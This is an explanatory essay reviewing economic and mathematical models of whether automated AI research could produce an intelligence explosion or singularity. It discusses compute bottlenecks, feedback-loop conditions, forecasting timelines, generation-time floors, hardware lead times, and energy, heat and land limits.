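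Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per employee. In their baseline model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises compute per employee by σ%. Their data, 27 firm-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, gave an estimate of 2.58. At that value, compute and labour would be good substitutes, and a software-only explosion would be possible if λ is larger than β.

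The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments that a company can run near the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more compute. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the full-scale model in the same proportion. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

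The two results differ so much because the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell relative to wages. As compute became relatively cheaper, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labour. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for these experiments, seemingly because they couldn't do without them.

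Neither estimate is solid, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute. They assumed that it was always one third of training compute at every company, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would cancel out if it were constant, but not if it changed over time. They acknowledge that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong", because their assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts the same data series on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why that regression fits almost perfectly.

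They acknowledge several other weaknesses. Their headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and they estimated many salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. Another factor, such as researchers becoming more productive, may affect both wages and compute use. The sample is also small, at four companies, and the model treats all labour as equal in quality. They note that the baseline has the better data of the two models, but that including training compute shouldn't have changed its estimate if the baseline were correct.

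Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. But in one check, calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate of σ from the baseline of 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. A σ below 1 means no lasting explosion, although the data can't rule out a value of 1.

Even so, at σ = 0.89 research could speed up a great deal before a shortage of compute stopped it. With equal weights and fixed compute, a thousand times the labour would raise research effort about 16-fold, and the ceiling would be about 325 times the starting level, compared with twice at σ = 0.5. An elasticity below 1 rules out endless growth, but whether compute prevents a large burst of progress depends on how far below 1 it is.

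In the second model, the bottleneck would also loosen without any new chips if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a number for how well researchers can extrapolate, but they keep it constant, which assumes that AI researchers are no better at extrapolating than human ones.

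### Several feedback loops at once

The model by Davidson and colleagues covers more than software. In it, growth is explosive if the economic feedback loop and the technological feedback loop between fields of research together overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

Loops that are too weak on their own can be strong enough together. Imagine two fields, software and hardware, with levels x and y:

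dx/dt = x^0.8 · y^0.3

dy/dt = y^0.8 · x^0.3

If hardware stayed constant, software would grow more slowly than an exponential, because 0.8 is below 1. The same would be true of hardware if software stayed constant. But if both start at the same level, they stay equal, and each grows at a rate proportional to x^1.1, so it reaches infinity in finite time. With many fields, modellers put all the exponents in a table, or matrix, and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the whole network. Growth is explosive if the eigenvalue is above 1.

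This is why a small amount of automation outside software can matter. Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. When they fully automate software research and automate 5% of other sectors, a singularity follows within six years. Their equations include fishing-out and the need to pay for research. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

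The result depends heavily on that last condition. How fast automation spreads depends partly on what AI can do and partly on what companies, regulators and customers let it do, so any delay on their part would weaken the result even if the technology were ready. Trammell's criticism also applies. He says that none of the models economists and AI forecasters had used by July 2026 included parallelization technology.

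Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These odds are judgements, not the output of a model. The software loop could move fastest because it needs no new factories, but Forethought considers it the least likely to sustain acceleration by itself.

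### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model of AI research to forecast when particular stages will arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one stage, the "Automated Coder", as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this stage from late 2029 to mid-2028.

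The group's next forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), relies mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

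The starting point, current uplift, is very uncertain. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly a lower bound, based on a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives about 44 months. A survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4, which would shorten the time to about 13 months, though the forecasters think employees probably overestimate the uplift.

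The full model includes trends in human labour and compute, and the effect of AI on the speed of research. The latest version also simulates the time needed to train a new system before a better algorithm has any effect. With this delay included, the forecast shows somewhat slower progress after the Automated Coder.

The forecasters assume some limits away. In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do eventually passes 100%, so no important coding task stays with humans permanently. They chose this because they think a permanent human advantage in some part of coding is unrealistic. The assumption removes one possible bottleneck, but human review of AI work could still slow a laboratory after AI can do every coding task.

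The model also has no separate equation for data and implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, guesses that modelling data would make the forecast a bit later. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, worries about delays nobody has thought of, so in a quarter of his simulated futures he makes the step from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task take at least six months. But the model also leaves out AI's help in designing and producing hardware, which would speed up progress. Halstead thinks including it would make it quite unlikely that the step takes more than five years.

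The forecasts exclude social limits on progress. The forecasters now say that their dates assume progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible", without, for example, a government stepping in to slow AI down. They were previously unclear about this. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for such delays, while some of them were assuming there would be none. The dates are therefore not predictions of when these systems will appear. Such a prediction would also need an estimate of how much people will slow progress, and even a modest slowdown would make the dates too early.

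### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop as it stands today. They ask whether AI progress is self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

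The return to research is the ratio λ/β from Jones's equation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have been growing roughly threefold a year. In the simple model with L = CA, a ratio of 1 is the borderline between explosive and non-explosive growth.

For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. They estimate the third quantity at 6.5, so the second has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

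Actual gains appear to be smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI sped up engineers, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. That is a compound gain of about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Faster engineers also don't raise total research effort by the same factor, since labour is only one part of research.

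They conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger. But this conclusion depends on which estimates are used. One estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and research inputs still triple each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. That is below the 9% from Anthropic's survey, so the feedback would be self-sustaining. With a speed-up of 2, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is only about 4% a point and the conclusion holds again.

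The growth of research inputs is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than 1 unless algorithmic progress has also sped up. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure because they found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research. They would like companies to publish such figures and to run experiments that randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get. A cheaper substitute for the experiments would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

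Their theoretical models include more limits than this calculation, and each limit weakens a link in the loop. Human labour can hold research back if AI does only some of the work. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, also finds that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. If a project's tasks are done one after another, and AI instantly completes those that used to take 80% of the time, the project becomes only five times faster. Shortages of compute for experiments or for running AI researchers can weaken the same link between capability and research. Too little data or training compute can prevent better algorithms from producing a more capable AI.

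The shortage of training compute is a separate problem from the one Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version of this, a better algorithm adds nothing until the laboratory has enough compute to use it:

capability = min(A, T) · T

where T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, capability rises until A reaches 10 and then stays at 100, however good the algorithms become. But the evidence has another possible explanation. Laboratories may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year, and with a fixed supply they might look for different ones.

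Progress could also stop early if AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training consists of two necessary steps, each taking half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any compute, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change works, such as making a program run faster, and less where checking is resource-intensive, such as designing a new architecture.

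An acceleration inside AI research also need not reach the economy. In one of their models, the "narrow" capability that improves algorithms is separate from the "broad" capability that raises economic output. Narrow capability can accelerate while broad capability doesn't, for instance because AI has too little data about practical work outside computing.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss political and social limits but don't give them their own terms in the equations. They note that regulation or slow adoption may keep humans in research jobs that could be automated. They also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and they warn that even small obstacles to releasing AI systems would reduce the revenue available for more compute. Revenue pays for compute in their fuller model, but their calculation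 of the 15% threshold leaves this loop out because they expect it to be slower. The threshold would therefore be the same if laboratories couldn't sell their systems.

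## The time each round of improvement takes

In most of the equations for AI research so far, an improvement to the AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to train the new system, test it and put it to work before that system can help build the next one. Ord argues that this wait, the generation time, matters more to whether a model reaches infinity than how much each round improves the AI.

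### Progress in steps

A differential equation such as dA/dt = A² updates A continuously, and from A = 1 it reaches infinity at t = 1. Ord replaces this kind of equation with one that updates A once per round:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

With f(A) = A² and the same start, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. This is faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after every round because finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. So if every round takes the same time, A is finite on every date, however steeply f rises.

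A singularity needs infinitely many rounds before some date, so the rounds have to get shorter. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth round and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A. Ord proves that A has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and A is finite on that date. If the second fails, even infinitely many rounds can't raise A above some fixed level. For example, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

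Even if the rounds shrink towards zero, their total time can be infinite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on have no finite total, though it takes more than 12,000 of them to fill ten years. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the rounds shrink only slightly faster, but they total about 101 years.

Ord builds two extreme cases from these sequences. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it passes 10^600 after four rounds, which take just over two years. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This case reaches a singularity after about 101 years, but A rises by only about 516 in the first 100. The theorem identifies which models reach infinity, but a model that never does can grow far more over any period that people care about.

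Generation time also differs from doubling time. Suppose every round takes three months, but the first doubles A, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by 16. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to about three weeks. It can keep falling towards zero without a singularity, because each round still takes three months.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how progress might accelerate once AI does all AI research. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. This λ is above the usual maximum of 1, which means that doubling the research force would more than double progress.

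By then a doubling takes about 15 days, while a large training run currently takes three months or more. To keep that pace, training would have to get much faster, each run would have to deliver about six doublings (a 64-fold improvement), or most gains would have to come without training a new model. Chan and colleagues say their figure holds only if no other bottleneck emerges.

### Computing speed with and without a floor

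Ord also credits Solomonoff with a simpler version of his equation for a growing community of machine researchers, in which improvement happens in explicit rounds. Suppose computing speed doubles after 24 months. AI researchers running on the new computers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after that takes 6, then 3, and so on. These times add up to 48 months, when computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

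Now suppose no round can be shorter than some minimum:

| Month | No floor | 3-month floor | 6-month floor | 12-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 48 | infinite | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 60 | – | 512 | 64 | 16 |
| 72 | – | 8,192 | 256 | 32 |

If each doubling takes at least three months, computing speed is 32 times its starting level in month 48. It then grows exponentially, doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year. Without any feedback, it would double every 24 months and reach 8 times its starting level by month 72.

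Up to month 45, the curve with a three-month floor is identical to the curve that goes to infinity, so an observer measuring only computing speed could not tell them apart even three months before the singularity. Ord argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. Evidence about the floor has to come from examining how short each step in the loop can get.

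The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that the floor has no effect until a round reaches it. If 21 of the first 24 months are instead research that speeds up with the computers, and the other three are factory work that doesn't, the rounds take 24, 13.5, 8.25 and 5.6 months. Computing speed in month 48 is then 8 instead of 32.

Even infinitely fast researchers could cut such a round only to an eighth of its length. The same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, limits any project in which AI speeds up only some of the tasks. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science.

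### What sets the floor

The training run is usually the longest single wait in AI research. Chan and colleagues think training runs are the most important of the slow processes, but say there is no direct evidence on how far such processes could hold back progress.

Training runs have been getting longer, though a singularity would require them to get shorter. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. It expects the growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because a longer run would leave a developer using outdated chips and algorithms.

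A short calculation reproduces that limit. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g and a run keeps the technology it started with, the best length for a run is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. This gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 a year, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about 32 days. Today's runs are therefore long partly by choice, and developers would shorten them if progress sped up.

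Efficiency gains could be used to shorten training runs. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for training can produce an equally capable model in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this to answer the objection in its title. Its rough median estimate is that software has to double five times for the pace of software progress to double. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, used entirely to halve training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

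Forethought's spreadsheet models give a longer delay. They begin when AI takes over all AI research, with software already improving about ten times as fast as today. If the latest training run took 100 days, software reaches infinity in about 16 months with retraining, compared with 5 months without it. If the run took 30 days, it takes 10 months with retraining. The delay is much more than 20% because the laboratories in these models haven't gradually shortened their training runs beforehand.

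But neither calculation includes a minimum training time. In the first, training time can halve repeatedly, and in the second, new training can improve the AI continuously. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't split training across enough chips.

It's not clear how far developers can shorten a training run by adding chips. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, calculates that one Microsoft site could do 23 such runs a month, whereas the original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. If the entire site could work on one run, it would finish in little more than a day. But extra chips don't shorten the steps that have to run one after another. Trammell says that shortening those steps requires technological advances such as faster chips.

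Developers can also avoid the main run by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. In *RSI-Master* (2026), AI agents get 12 hours for each attempt to improve a small language model through further training. These short attempts aren't complete rounds of the feedback loop, because the baseline agents ran on a different model, Kimi K3, and improving the small model didn't speed up their next attempt. Larger models also take longer to improve this way. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI would have run short of time and computing power for experiments if it had tried to scale up further training on a model with as much initial training as GPT-4.5.

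Ord says that some loops, such as an AI redesigning the software that manages its own tools and prompts, take only seconds. He expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model doesn't change. This is a judgement and doesn't follow from his theorem. If a short loop never ran out, improvement could continue without the delays of the longer loops.

Hardware takes much longer. At the far end, Ord puts the time to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips, at decades. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long it takes to expand computing with existing technology:

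| Step | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of AI chips | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Equipment for a factory upgrade takes 12 to 18 months just to arrive. Between 2010 and 2020, American chip factories took about two and a half years on average to build, and permits can add several more years. Some of these times could fall a lot. For example, xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and robots might one day speed up construction further.

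Epoch AI nevertheless expects lead times to grow by around a year for each tenfold increase in computing power, because larger expansions need new data centres and eventually new factories. If a company had to finish each tenfold expansion before starting the next, and the first four took one, two, three and four years, it would have 10,000 times as much computing power after ten years. The next tenfold increase would take another five years. Because each round takes longer than the last, growth is slower than exponential. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE*, its model of the whole economy, doesn't represent such delays very explicitly.

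### Experiments that run in calendar time

In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a broader argument about time. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He criticizes a scenario in which a newly created AI works out how to design proteins within hours, orders some from laboratories by email, and uses them to build nanotechnology two days later.

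Kelly replies that nobody can find out how cells age by reading and thinking alone, because the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and no amount of intelligence speeds up a cell's metabolism. Researchers can run a simulated cell faster, but they still have to check it against real cells, which they can't speed up in the same way. He expects AI to speed up science but not to produce instant results.

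A reader replied to Kelly that scientists already use detailed computer models of physical systems and that experimenting on such a model is a form of thinking, but conceded that the models won't cover everything. How much they cover depends on how well people already know the rules of the system. A computer can simulate chess exactly, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AlphaZero mastered the game in four hours of training. A simulated cell can only be as accurate as the measurements used to build it.

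Better experimental design can save time even without an accurate simulation. For example, suppose a treatment for ageing takes a year to show an effect, and researchers would normally need ten rounds of trials, each based on the last. An AI might get the same answer in three rounds by testing many well-chosen versions at once, which would save seven years. It couldn't go below one year without finding an earlier sign that the treatment works, and it would need slow trials to show that the early sign is reliable.

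Kelly's argument is much stronger for medicine or materials than for AI research. Most experiments in AI research are computations, so faster chips and better algorithms shorten them, and small tests can sometimes predict the results of large ones. An improvement loop confined to software could therefore run quickly, while the technologies people hope to get from it would still be limited by the time that trials and construction take. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems generally superior to humans might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time. Forethought considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect, but doubts that such data shortages would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

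### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He sketches an explosion that starts from today's exponential growth, which human researchers drive. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually A nears some ceiling and levels off. In the example with a three-month floor, the faster-than-exponential phase ends in month 45.

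The return to exponential growth also depends on each round multiplying A by the same factor. If each round added the same amount to A, growth would become linear. If each round multiplied A by a larger factor than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential even if every round took the same time.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, analyse a model of this last kind. They use the research equation with the same λ and β as Chan and colleagues, but a new idea adds to the AI research force only after a fixed delay. If the delay is three months, existing systems determine the size of the research force for the next three months, so progress in that period is finite. The same is true of every later period. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity.

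The delay makes a large difference early on. Without it, A reaches infinity in under 17 months in their example, which assumes a slightly faster start than Chan and colleagues do. With the delay, and with A constant for the three months before the start, a numerical solution gives A only about 10 times its starting level at that point. But A is about 50 times its starting level after two years and several thousand times after three. In the long run the logarithm of A doubles every 6.4 months, so A would go from a million to a trillion in one such period and to 10^24 in the next.

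Li and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't cover a system with an additional feedback that acts instantly. Better code that makes existing AI researchers cheaper to run might be close to instant, since a laboratory could install it within hours. As with Ord's loops that take seconds, its importance depends on how much improvement it allows before a laboratory has to train a new model.

Ord warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace never rose again, the world would still get a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

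Ord's floor is a general parameter, so it could also represent the time people take to review a system or a legally required wait. Ord doesn't model such delays, but he mentions enforced pauses and limits on monthly capability gains as possible restrictions, and suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times. If every improvement had to pass a one-day review before the next round could begin, there could be no singularity, but A could still double 365 times a year. A one-month review would lengthen a 24-month round by about 4% and a three-month round by a third. If the technical work took only a week, the one-month review would be about four fifths of the round.

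## Chip production, energy and materials

A laboratory can adopt better algorithms without constructing new buildings, but an economy that doubles every year or two also has to double its power stations, copper wire and chip factories. Some physical limits only make this growth slower or more expensive, while others cap the size of the economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* includes both kinds.

### From chips to output

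*GATE* models the feedback loop between investment and automation in three modules. The first tracks the world's stock of chips, Q, measured in operations per year, and software efficiency, S, which determines how much each operation accomplishes. In the second, larger training runs let AI do more kinds of task, and the compute left for running the trained systems determines how many "digital workers" each task gets. In the third, people, digital workers, buildings and machines produce output, which a hypothetical planner divides between consumption and investment.

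The second module adapts an idea from Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a few of the economy's tasks to doing all of them. Davidson's "FLOP gap", Δ, is the number of factors of ten in effective training compute between the point where AI starts to matter for the economy and the point where it can do everything. Between those points, the share of tasks that AI can do is

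f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log₁₀(c/c₀)/Δ

where f₀ is the share at the start, c is the size of the largest training run (adjusted for extra computation at run time), and c₀ is the size at which the share begins to rise.

If Δ is 5, each tenfold increase in c automates a fifth of the tasks people did at the start. A chip shortage that held c at a hundred times c₀ would leave people doing 60% of those tasks, which would hold back the whole economy because the elasticity of substitution between tasks in *GATE* is below 1. A limit on chips restricts output more when the gap Δ is wider. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the widest plausible gap in earlier studies is about ten orders of magnitude, and they think even the slowest takeoff would last only 30 to 40 years.

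### The price of expanding quickly

One buyer can order a few more chips at the going price, but the whole world can't double its stock of chips that way, because factories and their specialised equipment are scarce. *GATE* represents this with an adjustment cost. If x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the spending needed is

I = (Q/H) · [(1 + ax)^χ − 1]/(aχ)

Here H is the computation that a dollar of hardware delivers in a year, a sets how early the extra costs appear, and χ sets how steeply they rise. Without friction, the same chips would cost (Q/H) · x. Friction is milder for other capital, where fast expansion multiplies the normal cost by 1 + ax/2, with a separate value of a.

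The next table shows the cost of each unit as a multiple of the frictionless cost, with a = 1 and χ = 3. These values are illustrative, though the *GATE* documentation favours a χ above 2.

| Added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Compute | Other capital |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 300% | 7 | 2.5 |

The extra cost depends on the rate of expansion, so adding 30% is proportionally no more expensive when the stock is a thousand times larger. Adjustment costs therefore slow growth without capping the size of the economy or ruling out any speed of growth. With the values in the table, a planner who spent a thousand times the value of all existing chips could add 13 times the existing stock within a year. Real chip factories take years to build whatever the buyer pays, so the formula probably understates the limit most when growth is fastest.

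Chips also wear out and become obsolete. *GATE* cites an estimate of about 30% a year, which means that 30% net growth needs new chips worth 60% of the stock. While heat is not yet a problem, effective compute grows at

growth of S + x − 0.3

If deliveries of new chips stopped, x would be zero and the hardware stock would halve in a little over two years. Effective compute could still grow, because algorithms that halve the computation needed every 9 to 16 months improve at a continuous rate of 52% to 92% a year. Subtracting the loss of hardware leaves growth of 22% to 62% a year. But software research also needs compute, so a shrinking stock might slow it.

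### Ceilings on efficiency and heat

Hardware and software efficiency each have a maximum in *GATE*. For hardware, the model takes the growth rate that research would otherwise achieve and multiplies it by

Λ = log(H_max/H)/log(H_max/H₀)

where H₀ is the starting level. Λ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the maximum, and it falls early. If the maximum is a thousand times the starting level, a tenfold improvement leaves two thirds of the original growth rate and a hundredfold improvement leaves one third. Suppose hardware would otherwise improve by 35% a year. A hundredfold gain then takes about 25 years instead of 15, although the ceiling is still a factor of ten away.

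A separate ceiling represents heat. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and beyond some point extra chips would warm the planet or damage themselves. The compute that people can use is

Q/(1 + Q/C_L), with C_L = 2 × 10^38 operations a year

When the stock of chips equals C_L, half of it is usable. With ten times as many chips, usable compute reaches only 91% of C_L. C_L is the amount of compute that 1% of the solar energy reaching the Earth could power at 4 × 10^15 operations per joule, the highest efficiency thought possible for the present type of transistor.

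Erdil and Besiroglu use 10^15 operations a second as a rough figure for a human brain. At that rate, computing power at the ceiling C_L could run over six quadrillion simulated workers, or about 800,000 for every living person.

Chips would have to become far more efficient first. *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, describes a current eight-chip server that performs about 30 × 10^15 operations a second on 12 kilowatts. C_L assumes about 1,600 times as many operations per joule. With current servers, the same heat would support about 500 simulated workers per person. Even this leaves room for years of explosive growth, so heat from computing would not prevent such growth from beginning.

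### Inputs that investment cannot increase

*GATE* lets users add an input F, such as land or natural resources, whose quantity never changes. Output is then

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

where T is the work done by people and AI, K is machines and buildings, and A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. Take μ = 0.1, so that land earns a tenth of all income, and suppose AI makes it possible to multiply T and K together. Each further increase then adds proportionally less to output, so growth slows, but output has no upper limit.

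The absence of an upper limit comes from the form of the equation, in which the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is exactly 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting share of income, output could never rise more than tenfold:

| T and K multiplied by | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 63 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 9.9 |

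Land's present share of income can't show which column is right, since both start from a tenth. That depends on whether people could keep finding ways to produce more on the same land. The evidence on this comes from an economy that has never had to grow a hundredfold on the same land.

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how important such inputs would have to be to prevent explosive growth. In their model, better technology partly makes up for the lack of additional land. They use an estimate from research on American productivity that doubling research investment eventually raises productivity by about 25%, a factor of 2^0.32. Growth accelerates if the inputs that investment can increase have returns to scale above 0.68, because 0.68 and 0.32 add up to 1. If technology improves this way in the equation above, μ would have to be at least 0.32 to prevent acceleration.

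They also use history to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Economic growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, the rate of population growth, appeared in that time. A statistical rule for events of this kind gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten. A single past event is very weak evidence, and after looking at specific resources they put the chance substantially lower.

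On land, they point out that towns and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. On energy, they calculate that use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold with no improvement in efficiency, which allows explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. (A hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year, so some years would have to be faster than others to pass 30%.)

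The third candidate is physical capital, which might take too long to build. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with peaks near 15%, so the 30% threshold is only twice China's peak rate, and AI would be available to help reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that land, energy or capital would block explosive growth, though they accept that an acceleration might be short and end before growth reached 30%.

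Land and energy limits are less independent than they look, because solar power takes up land. Sunlight at ground level averages very roughly 200 watts per square metre, and good solar panels convert about a fifth of it to electricity. Generating a hundred times today's energy use this way would take about 50 million square kilometres of tightly packed panels, an area equal to half of all habitable land. Some panels could go in deserts or on oceans, but those on habitable land would compete with farms and forests for space.

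### How long energy use could grow at 30% a year

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. One per cent of that is 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times present use. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach this level in

ln 60/ln 1.3 ≈ 16 years

If output grew by 30% a year but the energy needed per unit of output halved every five years, energy use would grow by about 13% a year and reach the same level in about 33 years. Output would then be about 5,900 times its present level, compared with 60 times in the first case.

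Different estimates of sunlight and energy use shift these dates less than one might expect. The heat limit in *GATE* implies that 1% of sunlight is about 1,600 terawatts, which moves the first date to 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu use a much lower figure for sunlight (44,000 terawatts) and a higher one for present energy use (40 terawatts), which moves the same date to nine years.

The assumption about efficiency matters more. Over 33 years, the energy used per unit of output would have to fall to about a hundredth of today's level. Computing might achieve that, but heavy industry couldn't while making the same materials. For example, smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours, and the theoretical minimum for the standard process is around 6, so energy use could halve but fall little further.

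Adding 1% to the heat the Earth gives off would raise its temperature by about 0.6°C, before any climate feedbacks. If energy use grew by 30% a year, the added heat would reach 10%, and the warming about 6°C, less than nine years later. The warming also depends on the energy source, because nuclear and fossil fuels add heat by releasing stored energy, whereas solar panels mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway.

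Waste heat therefore limits how large an economy on Earth can get and how long it can grow at 30% a year, but it doesn't stop growth from reaching that rate.

### Limits without an equation

The documentation of *GATE* lists several physical omissions from the model, in addition to training data and rules that reserve certain jobs for people. The model includes power in the cost of compute but has no explicit electricity supply, so it can't run short of power stations or transmission lines. It also doesn't track the capacity of advanced chip factories, and uses the adjustment cost as a stand-in. It omits raw materials, except for whatever a user chooses to represent with F.

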